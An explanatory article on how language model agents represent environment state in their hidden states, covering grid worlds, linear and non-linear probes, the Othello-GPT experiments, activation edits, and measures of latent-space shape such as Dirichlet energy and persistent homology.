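# How language models encode the state of their environment, and the shape of the latent space that results

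## Agents, environment states and hidden states

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts how it continues. It cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and updates those lists many times before it produces the next token. A language model agent is such a model connected to an environment, which can be a shopping website, a code repository, a text adventure or a maze. A program describes the situation in text, the model writes an action, and the program carries it out and describes the result.

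Facts about the environment, such as where the agent stands and which doors are open, can influence the action only through the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers. Researchers therefore ask whether they can recover these facts from the hidden states, whether the arrangement of the hidden states resembles the layout of the environment, and whether the model relies on this information when it picks an action.

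An agent's success at a task is a poor guide to how well it can answer questions about its environment. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had language models play text games with rooms, boxes, keys and locks, then quizzed them about the layout. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of its tasks and answered 50% of the quiz correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed only 34% of its tasks but answered 59% correctly. The comparison is a little rough because the answer key depended on what each agent had had the chance to see.

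### The agent loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote the loop down in a form that still fits most agents. At step t the model has a context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

which is the record of all observations o and actions a so far, and it picks the next action with probability π(a_t | c_t). To the actions that the environment accepts they added free text, which they call thoughts. A thought joins the context and leaves the environment as it was. No door opens because the model has written that it should, so a thought matters only through its effect on later tokens.

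Current models produce a lot of reasoning text. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, in a small grid world. It wrote a median of 1,480 reasoning tokens before each move.

Agents differ in how much of an episode's history they keep in the model's context, which is the model's only access to that history. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) instructs developers to remove the reasoning of earlier turns from a conversation. Okcu and colleagues kept even less, since each of their prompts shows the current grid and whether the agent holds the key, but no earlier moves.

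### Environment states and the state graph

Here is a grid of the kind these studies use, reduced to a size that fits in the head.

```
    0 1 2 3 4 5 6
0   # # # # # # #
1   # A . . # # #
2   # . . . D G #
3   # K . . # # #
4   # # # # # # #
carrying key: no
```

A is the agent, K is a key, D is a locked door, G is the goal, # is a wall and a dot is free floor. The agent can move UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. It picks up the key by walking onto it and opens the door by walking into it with the key. Without the key, the door acts as a wall. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

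The environment state is the set of facts that, with the next action, determine what happens next. Here it has four entries, (x, y, has key, door open), where x is the column and y the row. The agent starts in (1, 1, no, no). Position alone is not enough, because moving RIGHT from (3, 2) takes the agent into the doorway if it has the key and leaves it in place if it does not. Given all four entries and the action, knowing earlier states does not improve the prediction of the next state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) call this the Markov property in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

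The state graph has one node for each state and an arrow for each move between states. It is larger than the floor plan. The grid has eleven cells the agent can stand on, but its state graph has 28 nodes, in three sheets:

- Without the key, there are eight nodes, one for each cell of the left-hand room except the key's own cell.
- With the key and the door still shut, there are nine, one for each cell of the room.
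- With the door open, there are eleven, because the doorway and the goal are now within reach.

The agent can walk back and forth within a sheet, but the arrows between sheets run one way. Two moves lead from the first sheet to the second, since the agent can step onto the key from above or from the right, and one move leads from the second to the third. The shortest route from start to goal takes seven moves and crosses all three sheets. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. In the real experiment by Okcu and colleagues, a nine-by-nine grid with 39 walkable cells gave 142 valid states.

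An environment is fully observable if each observation determines its state, as the printout above does. If the program dropped the last line and left the K on the map after the agent had taken it, the environment would be partially observable. The same text would describe two different states, and the agent could tell them apart only from a record of earlier moves. In Liu and colleagues' games, an agent learns that a box is locked only by trying to open it. Kaelbling and colleagues use a corridor of four cells, three of which look identical. An agent that reacts only to its current observation must behave the same way in all three. To do better, it needs memory, and in general a running estimate of how likely each state is (a belief state).

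Most of the grid-world work deliberately avoids this complication. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fully observable grid, partly because language model agents, including frontier models, did badly when they saw only part of the grid. For instance, they backtracked needlessly. With partial observability, it would have been hard to separate failures of memory from other failures.

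### Hidden states and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that word or symbol. Every layer then reads from the stream and adds something to it. In the notation of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), slightly adapted, the vector h for token t changes at layer ℓ as follows:

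h_t^(ℓ+1) = h_t^(ℓ) + Attn_t^(ℓ) + MLP_t^(ℓ)

The attention term (Attn) brings in information from the streams of other tokens. The MLP term comes from a small network inside the layer and depends only on the token's own stream. The value of h for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation, and the space of these vectors is the latent space. Hidden states are different from environment states, although the field calls both "states". The environment state of the small grid has four entries. A hidden state of gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 components, and the model has 24 layers, so for a nine-by-nine grid with one token per cell, it produces 81 × 24 = 1,944 hidden states for the cells alone.

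None of the 2,880 components has to mean anything by itself, so there is no reason to expect a particular one to represent the door. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying the same rotation to the whole residual stream and to the matrices that read from and write to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers mostly study directions, angles and distances between vectors, because such a rotation preserves their relations. Their usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property of the environment from hidden states.

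The choice of token also matters, because in these models a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. When the model processes the top left corner of the grid, it has not yet processed the key further down, so no probe could find the key in that hidden state. Okcu and colleagues therefore read the hidden states at the last three tokens of the prompt, where the whole grid is available, and at the last three tokens of the reasoning, just before the action.

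### Geometry and topology

Suppose someone collects a hidden state for each of the nine cells in the left-hand room and plots them as points. The plot could resemble the room in its geometry, its topology or both. Geometry covers the distances, angles and curvature of a set of points. Topology covers which points connect and which loops or holes exist, whatever the distances.

Draw the room on a rubber sheet and pull the right-hand edge outwards. The geometry changes, since the third column is now far from the second. The topology does not: each cell has the neighbours it had before, and every route takes as many moves. Now build a wall in the middle cell, (2, 2), instead. The remaining eight cells form a ring around a hole. The trip from (1, 2) to (3, 2) used to take two moves and now takes four, and no amount of stretching would have produced the hole. (Strictly speaking, four cells in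 a square already form a loop of moves. The usual convention fills in these smallest loops, so that open floor has no holes.)

A set of hidden states could therefore preserve the room's topology but not its geometry, like a copy of the room that has been bent and stretched.

The environment also has more than one shape that a latent space could copy. On the floor plan, an agent at (3, 3) is in the same place whether or not it has the key. In the state graph, getting from the state without the key to the state with it takes four moves, two to fetch the key and two to come back, and no path leads the other way. Distances between points are the same in both directions, so they can't represent this one-way path on their own. A claim that a latent space has the shape of the environment is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which shape.

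### Decodable, shaped, used

Evidence about an agent's internals can support three claims. The state may be decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from hidden states on data not used to train the probe. The hidden states may be shaped like the environment, in geometry or at least in topology. The agent may also use the information, meaning that its action depends on it. None of these claims implies the next, though people easily infer one from another.

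Facts about the state can be decodable from a latent space that does not reflect the layout of the room. A model could give each of the 28 states its own direction, at right angles to all the others, which is easily possible in 2,880 dimensions. A weighted sum of components would then recover has key, or any other fact about the state, without error. But all 28 points would be equally far apart, so neighbouring cells would be no closer together than opposite corners. A probe would fail on such a code if it were tested on states missing from its training data, which is a good reason to test probes that way, as Okcu and colleagues did. Passing this harder test shows that the code has some regularity, but not that the regularity is the layout of the room.

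Experiments show that a model's hidden states can take on the shape of its environment without the model being able to use that shape. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) gave models long random walks over a grid whose cells carried arbitrary words. The hidden states of neighbouring words moved closer together until their arrangement resembled the grid. Yet the models mostly failed at simple tasks that required the layout, such as naming the word two steps away from a given one. The paper calls a representation inert when it can be decoded but plays no causal part in the response at hand. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) then found that worked examples from other grids improved the answers while the measured shape hardly changed,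 so a model can get better at using a representation without much change in its shape.

A probe can recover information from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, imagine a hidden state in two parts, where one part holds a perfect description of the world and later layers read only the other. A probe would succeed, but the description would have no effect. To establish use, researchers need to intervene by editing the hidden states during a run and checking whether behaviour changes. An edit that changes nothing is weaker evidence than one that changes behaviour because, as Li and colleagues note, a transformer may write the same information to the residual stream at several layers, and editing one of them may not be enough.

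### What counts as a world model

The term "world model" turns up constantly in this literature, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) remarks that it lacks a precise definition. Here it means internal information about the environment that researchers can recover from hidden states and that affects the model's output. Matsutani and colleagues work with nearly the same definition, and both follow Li and colleagues, whose version is more exact. Let w be the full situation in the environment, α the program that prints it as text, f₁ the layers of the network up to the point where someone reads the hidden states, and φ a function that reduces the situation to a simple description, such as (x, y, has key, door open). The hidden states contain a world model if there is a simple function g with

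g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

at least to a good approximation. The word "simple" carries most of the weight. If g could be any function at all, a network that merely passed its input along would qualify, and g would be doing the work. A linear probe is the standard choice. Li and colleagues then add the causal condition separately, so that one can ask whether a network contains a world model before asking whether it uses one. For general-purpose language models they expect, at most, local world models that hold over a limited range of inputs.

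This definition allows the latent space to have any shape. A model that represented the grid's 28 states as 28 unrelated directions would have a world model of the grid, provided its actions depended on those directions.

The definition also doesn't require any ability to predict what happens next, whereas its main rival does. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a separate network to generate what a game environment does, and then trained a small controller with its help. A recent survey, also called *World Models* (2026), similarly defines a world model as one that predicts how an environment evolves and how that depends on the agent's actions. By that standard, decoding the agent's current position would be at best a first step. The looser definition suits the evidence better, since most experiments on language models test for the current state and far fewer test for a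 transition function, but a model that meets it should not get credit for meeting the stricter one.

### Printed states and inferred states

In an experiment by Okcu and colleagues, a linear probe decoded whether the agent had the key before the model began reasoning. It was 100% accurate on states the probe had not seen. The prompt already contained the answer, so the model only had to carry it forward to the token being probed.

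Such facts almost certainly survive in the hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost all parameter settings, two different prompts give two different hidden states at the last token. This holds even for a network with random weights, before any training. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no two prompts with the same hidden state. The proof assumes smooth components and unrounded weights, so it does not strictly cover gpt-oss-20b, which stores most of its weights at about four bits each. Even so, that model's hidden states very probably contain all the information in the prompt.

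A successful readout of a printed fact shows that the fact is available in a simple format at a particular place, but not that the model worked anything out. Printed facts are not always available in this way. The agent's position appeared in the same prompts as plainly as the key did, yet the non-linear probes of Okcu and colleagues identified the agent's exact cell only about a third of the time.

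Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function of the input could recover the same state. The printed grid fails this test because a linear function of the text gives the agent's row without a neural network. If the prompt is represented as a list of which symbol stands in which cell, the function multiplies each cell's row number by 1 if the symbol there is an A and by 0 otherwise, then adds the results to get the agent's row.

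When the model gets only the starting layout and a list of moves, without the printed grid, no linear function of the move list gives the agent's correct final row, even for two moves in a nearly empty room. From (1, 1), the sequence UP, DOWN ends in row 2 because the first move hits the wall. DOWN, UP and UP, UP both end in row 1, and DOWN, DOWN ends in row 3. A linear function would add one fixed number for the first move and another for the second, so the final rows of the two mixed sequences would have the same total as those of the two uniform ones, but the totals are 3 and 4. If a linear probe can still read the row from the hidden states, the layers in between have computed how the wall affects the agent's position.

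## How probes read a state: the Othello experiments

In the board game Othello, the list of moves determines the colour of every disc, but anyone who has only the list must work the colours out. Black and white take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose black starts on D4 and E5, and white on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White answers with C6, which traps the same disc along a diagonal and turns it white again. The record of the game is now "C5 C6", which does not include D5, even though the disc there has changed colour twice.

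Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, hidden states with 512 components and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 tournament games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-games copy, 5.17% for the tournament copy and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

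### Fitting a probe

To find out whether the network keeps track of the discs, researchers run it on many games and save its hidden state h at a chosen layer after each move. A separate program replays the same moves and notes whether each square is black, white or empty. For each square, the researchers then fit a function from the hidden state to the right answer, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The simplest such function is a linear probe,

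p = softmax(W h),

where W has three rows of 512 weights. Each row gives a weighted sum of the components of h, which serves as the score for one answer, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting means adjusting W to minimise the average of −log p for the right answer (the cross-entropy). The whole board takes 64 × 3 = 192 rows, and each row is a direction in the latent space.

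A non-linear probe puts a small neural network in place of the weighted sum:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ h)).

Here W₂ computes a set of intermediate sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the rest. Zeroing the negative sums lets the probe detect combinations of features that no weighted sum can. For a numerical property, such as an agent's row in a grid, a regression replaces the classifier and is usually scored by R², the share of the property's variance that it explains.

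### What a good score has to beat

For Othello, a probe accuracy of 75% is close to worthless. Li and colleagues found that a probe that always answers "empty" is right 47% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got 61.8% without any hidden states, by choosing the most common answer for each square at each point in the game.

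An untrained network is a stricter baseline, because its random weights scramble the record of moves without erasing it. On a randomly initialised copy of Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues' linear probes were correct about 73% of the time. Only accuracy above that level can be attributed to training.

Other controls test the probe itself. The random-features control replaces each hidden state with random numbers unrelated to the game. A probe can then fit its training examples only by memorising them or by exploiting imbalanced labels, so a good score on the test set would point to a flaw in the experiment. A control task keeps the hidden states but gives each input an arbitrary label, which stays the same whenever that input recurs. If the probe learns these labels about as well as the real ones, its success with the real ones may be due more to its own capacity than to the network. Garg (2026),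 in *How High Is 0.6?*, traces the underlying concern, that a flexible probe can learn the task by itself, to Hewitt and Liang (2019).

Li and colleagues split their examples into training and test sets at random, so two nearly identical positions, one move apart in the same game, could land on opposite sides of the split. Nanda and colleagues avoided this by testing on 1,000 games that were not used to train the probe. In Othello, holding out whole games is nearly as good as holding out board states, because random games seldom reach the same position after the opening. In a small grid world, every state recurs constantly, so the examples must be split by state.

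Garg adds a baseline that needs no network at all. It is a floor, the best score that a classifier can reach from a deliberately limited description of the input. With a ceiling for what the full input allows, the probe's score becomes

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

the share of the available gap that the probe recovers. For Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. The most demanding floor uses a description that includes who placed each disc and how long ago, but leaves out every flip. It is right 80% of the time, so a probe has only the last fifth of the scale in which to show that the network has worked out the flips.

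### Black and white, mine and yours

Li and colleagues' linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer of the copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games, not much better than on the untrained network. Their non-linear probes brought the error down to 1.7%. The paper concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board and that the representation is fundamentally non-linear.

The probe may have computed the board itself, rather than reading it from the network, a doubt that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. A test on an untrained network partly addresses this. The same kind of non-linear probe still got 25.4% of squares wrong there, so it couldn't reconstruct the flips from a scrambled record of moves. But it could still have completed a board that the trained network had only partly computed.

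Nanda and colleagues took the same trained network and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes got up to 99.6% of squares right. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks and found the same jump in accuracy. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong at its best layer.

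| Study | Network | Linear, colour | Non-linear, colour | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 | – |
| Li and colleagues | tournament games | 23.6 | 9.4 | – |
| Li and colleagues | random games | 20.4 | 1.7 | – |
| Nanda and colleagues | random games | 25.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Hazineh and colleagues | random games | 24.2 | – | 0.5 |

The reason for the jump fits into four lines of arithmetic. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then c = m × p:

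| m | p | c |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |
| +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |

Suppose a weighted sum a·m + b·p + k were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, and adding these gives k > 0. The two white rows require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which gives k < 0, so no choice of weights works. If a hidden state stores m and p along two directions, a linear probe can read either of them perfectly but not the colour.

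A non-linear probe manages it with only two intermediate sums:

c = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1.

When m and p agree, one of the two terms is 2 and the result is +1. When they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is −1. This largely settles whether the network or the probe computed the board. The non-linear probes of Li and colleagues did some of the computation, but they only needed to multiply two quantities that the network had already made available.

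The linear colour probe's overall accuracy overstates how well it reads colour. About 47% of squares are empty over a game, and emptiness is easy to read because it depends only on whether a move to that square appears in the record. If the probe gets all the empty squares right and 75% of squares overall, it names a disc's colour correctly about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Garg's analysis supports this, with the linear colour probe at 74%, below the 80% floor that ignores flips. The linear mine/yours probe reaches 99% and recovers 92% of the gap above its own floor.

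In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels for this task. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the mover, and the rule is the same for both players, so a network that uses relative labels needs to learn it only once. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the mover's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's, that is, to every second token.

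Whether a code is linear therefore always depends on the choice of labels. If the network had stored colour and player instead, mine/yours would have been their product, and a linear probe for mine/yours would have failed. A linear probe can even recover colour if it is fitted only on positions where black is to move, because p is then constant and colour and ownership are the same thing. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and stores the square of a distance, which could be described as a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for the quantity in Newton's law. A failed linear probe shows only that one description of the state doesn't match the network's directions, which also matters for a disputed linear probe of a grid-world agent.

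### Changing the board inside the network

Only edits to the hidden states can show whether the network uses the board.

With a linear probe, the edit can be a single addition,

h′ = h + α w,

where w is the probe's direction for the desired label (say, "D5 is mine") and α sets the strength. Li and colleagues, who had only non-linear probes to work with, instead adjusted h in small steps until the probe reported the new board. Either way, the rules of Othello say exactly how the legal moves should change. After black's opening move C5, white can legally play C4, C6 or E6. If the edit turns the disc on D5 back to white, C6 should drop out and B5, D3 and F5 should come in. No legal game has this board after one move, so the network can't have memorised what follows it.

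Li and colleagues ran 1,000 such edits to boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 to boards that it can't. For each, they took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the new board for reachable boards and 2.59 for unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The result on unreachable boards matters more, because correlations learned from real games would have little reason to hold there.

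Simply adding a vector to the model's activations worked just as well. Nanda and colleagues averaged 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc this way and 0.02 when they removed one, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. They also found directions that represent whether a disc has just been flipped, and subtracting one of these reduced the average from 1.686 errors to 0.486.

Both groups had to edit several layers. In one case that Li and colleagues illustrate, the layer after the edit restored the disc's original colour. They got the best results by editing from the middle of the network to the last layer.

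Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another real run. One could run the network on "C5 C6" and on "C5 C4", copy the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's predictions change to match the first's. Patching needs no probe and uses only vectors that the network itself produced, but it copies everything in the hidden state, so a change in behaviour doesn't reveal which part caused it. Hazineh and colleagues used an intermediate method. They ran the probe's linear map backwards to turn the hidden state for one board into a hidden state for another, one layer at a time, then compared the predictions with those for the real second board.

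Their results show that a probe can decode a board state that the network does not use to choose moves. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes were at or near their most accurate there. A one-layer network, small enough to study completely, played about 95% legal moves. A linear probe could read roughly 90% of its board, but editing that board did not steer its moves, so the representation was inert. Four layers with one attention head each were enough for the edits to start working.

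Erasing removes a direction instead of adding one. For a unit vector u, the edit is

h′ = h − (u · h) u,

which sets the component along u to zero. If behaviour suffers, something in that direction mattered. Erasure can also show whether the network holds a second copy of the information. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, erased the two directions that separate the three labels of a square after layer 5 and fitted a new probe to what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. The paper treats 33% as chance, which is a little odd, since always answering "empty" would usually do better. Still, the drop leaves little room for a spare linear copy of the board at that layer.

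The 192 directions also turn out to have a common structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe with one vector r for each square, one vector f for each label and a single linear map M for the whole board. It scores the claim that square s has label c as

rₛᵀ M(h) f_c.

This probe reads the board with 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, while the separate linear probes need 98,304. Multiplying its parts together gives nearly the same directions that the separate probes found independently. Edits based on it, including edits to several squares at once, left almost no errors in the predicted moves. The network evidently has something like a reusable code for "this label on that square", which a list of 192 unrelated directions would not have shown.

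### Other model families

The original experiments all used one kind of small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models on Othello games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language often raised error rates. GPT-2's error rate on tournament games was 5.6% when trained from scratch and 13.6% when it started from its language-trained weights.

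Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal states by learning a linear map from one model's final hidden states to another's and measuring how well they then lined up. The cosine similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, which they present as considerably stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes. That seems too generous, because the method compares models only with each other, and two models trained on the same games could have similar hidden states for other reasons, such as both encoding how far the game has progressed. The aligned models were also trained on only 20,000 games each, and when those games were random, the models still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. The paper is good evidence that many architectures can learn to predict legal moves, but the case that a network encodes the board and that this encoding affects its moves still rests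 on the per-square probes and edits.

### One board or many local rules

A network could pass all these tests without containing anything like a compact procedure for playing Othello. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined individual neurons and found many local rules. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the encoded states of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 already belongs to the other side, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The encoded state of a square can switch back and forth between layers before it settles.

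The move predictions also depend on many local detectors. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that identify 75.2% of them almost perfectly. Other neurons track little more than the move number, which helps rule out corner squares in the first few moves, when they can't be legal. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned many independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a succinct algorithm.

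Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the state of the board. In layer 5, trees of at most four questions explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's predictions largely intact, while deleting them made the predictions much worse. The researchers also switched off the neurons that respond when one particular line of discs makes a square playable. Outside the central 4×4 area, the predicted probability of that move fell by 0.062 on average when this line made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different line did. These neurons therefore affect the network's predictions, but the modest size of the effect suggests that other mechanisms contribute.

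The network may not always need the full board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move on, the correct legal moves could sometimes be read at an earlier layer than the correct board. This became more common towards the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are playable, so a shortcut can be enough. Yet in the same late positions, editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. The network seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

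The bag of heuristics describes how the network computes the board and the moves, which is consistent with the finding that it represents the board as an intermediate step. Many of the local rules write to the same mine/yours directions, many of the pattern detectors respond to the state of the board, and edits along those directions change the moves to match. A commenter on the post pointed out that the obvious procedure, replaying the game move by move, can take up to 60 sequential steps, while the network has eight layers. Any solution that fits in those layers has to do much of its work in parallel, and even a tidy algorithm spread out this way would look like many local checks.

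Further support for a shared board comes from *MetaOthello*, in which Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once, mixing standard Othello with variants such as one where trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The directions for the two games were similar but not identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.67. Adding a direction from the standard-Othello probe still edited the variant's board nearly as well as adding one from the variant's own probe. In another test, they kept the rules but scrambled which token stood for which square. The two sets of directions then looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. We would have little reason to expect this transfer if the board were just a by-product of one game's local rules.

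The objection is right that local rules may hold only for the kind of games that produced them. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that the random-games network gives to illegal moves, which reaches 7.1% by move 58. (This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate above, which counts only the top prediction.) Linear probes on the network's hidden states can tell whether a move it has been fed is legal, and can distinguish between moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn. A score based on the distance between successive hidden states requires no labelled examples, and ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

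The network trained on tournament games does much worse. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which such a network accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another, even though both openings lead to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. An earlier sign of the difference was that Li and colleagues' best non-linear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong for the network trained on tournament games and 1.7% for the one trained on random games. There are far fewer tournament games, and they leave large parts of the state graph unvisited because tournament players avoid most legal moves. Almost all the evidence that a network has a single board it can rely on comes from networks trained on 20 million random games.

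## Measuring the shape of a latent space

A probe can recover an Othello board from hidden states without showing how the hidden states for different boards are arranged relative to each other. To study that arrangement, researchers usually compute one point for each environment state, often by averaging hidden states over many prompts, and compare the distances between the points with the moves between the states. Several measures make this comparison, and each can give misleading results for different reasons.

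Suppose an environment has four states in a ring, with moves in both directions between A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A. Ideally, the four points would lie in that order at the corners of a unit square. Here are three ways to spoil the arrangement:

- Swapped: B and C trade places, so two of the four moves now run along diagonals.
- Squashed: A and B are only 0.1 apart, and so are C and D, which leaves a thin rectangle.
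- Raised: A and C move 0.45 above the plane of the square, and B and D move 0.45 below it.

| Arrangement | Correlation with number of moves | Normalised Dirichlet energy | Loop appears at | Loop vanishes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.414 |
| Swapped | −0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.414 |
| Squashed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.005 |
| Raised | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.414 |

### Plots, distances and neighbours

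Most studies start with a plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. In the raised arrangement, the height varies slightly less than the other two coordinates, so a plot of the first two components leaves it out and shows a perfect square. With the height included, the sides are 1.35 long and the diagonals 1.41, so the four points are almost equally far apart. Another 0.05 of height would make them exactly equidistant and remove all trace of the ring, as if each state had its own unrelated direction.

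Real plots have left out bends in this way. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) re-examined the language model Mistral 7B's representations of weekdays and months, which earlier work had plotted as circles. A third component showed that the circles weave up and down. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) similarly warns neuroscientists that PCA optimises one statistical property of the data, and that the picture it produces need not match the most intuitive explanation.

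Correlating latent distances with graph distances (the number of moves between states) uses all the dimensions. It detects the swapped arrangement, where neighbours are on average further apart than non-neighbours, but misses the raised one, because the diagonals are still slightly longer than the sides. The six distances between four points are not independent, since moving one point changes three of them. A fairer significance test shuffles the labels many times and recomputes the correlation each time. With four states, even a perfect correlation means little, because a third of all labellings put the ring in the right order by chance.

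Normalised Dirichlet energy compares neighbours with all pairs:

E = (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring states) / (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs).

In the square, each of the four sides contributes 1 to the denominator and each of the two diagonals contributes 2, so E = 4/8 = 0.5. In the swapped arrangement, two moves run along sides and two along diagonals, which gives 6/8 = 0.75. Random labels give 0.67 on average, and equidistant points also give 0.67. Without the denominator, halving all distances in the latent space would cut the energy to a quarter without changing the shape.

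The squashed arrangement also scores 0.5. By Pythagoras, the squared diagonals of any rectangle have the same sum as its squared sides, so the ratio is the same for every rectangle, however thin. Low energy means that neighbours are close together relative to the whole cloud, but it doesn't guarantee that the ring is still open.

An adjacency probe takes the hidden states of two environment states and predicts whether a move connects them. Adding up a separate score for each state can't work here. The pairs A–D and B–C are neighbours while A–C and B–D are not, yet both sets of pairs contain the same four states and would get the same total. The probe has to multiply components, as in

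score = hᵢᵀ M hⱼ + b,

where fitting sets the matrix M and the number b. With the square centred on the origin, M can be the identity matrix, since the products are 0 for neighbours and −0.5 for opposite corners.

This probe also succeeds on the swapped arrangement, where neighbours are not the closest points, by using only the vertical coordinate. If each state has its own direction, M can simply store the graph. An adjacency probe therefore tests whether the connections are decodable, not whether the latent space has their shape, and it needs a test on pairs that were missing from its training data. (Researchers use both this probe and Dirichlet energy on graphs that a model picks up from its prompt.)

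### Growing balls and counting holes

Persistent homology detects pieces and holes in a set of points at every scale. It places a ball around each point and grows all the balls together. The scale is their common diameter, so two balls touch when the scale equals the distance between their centres. The method connects two points when their balls touch, and fills in a triangle when all three of its corners are connected.

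Below scale 1, the square is four separate points. At scale 1, its four sides appear and enclose a loop. At scale √2 ≈ 1.414, the diagonals appear, triangles fill the middle, and the loop vanishes. The loop's persistence is the difference between these two scales, about 0.414.

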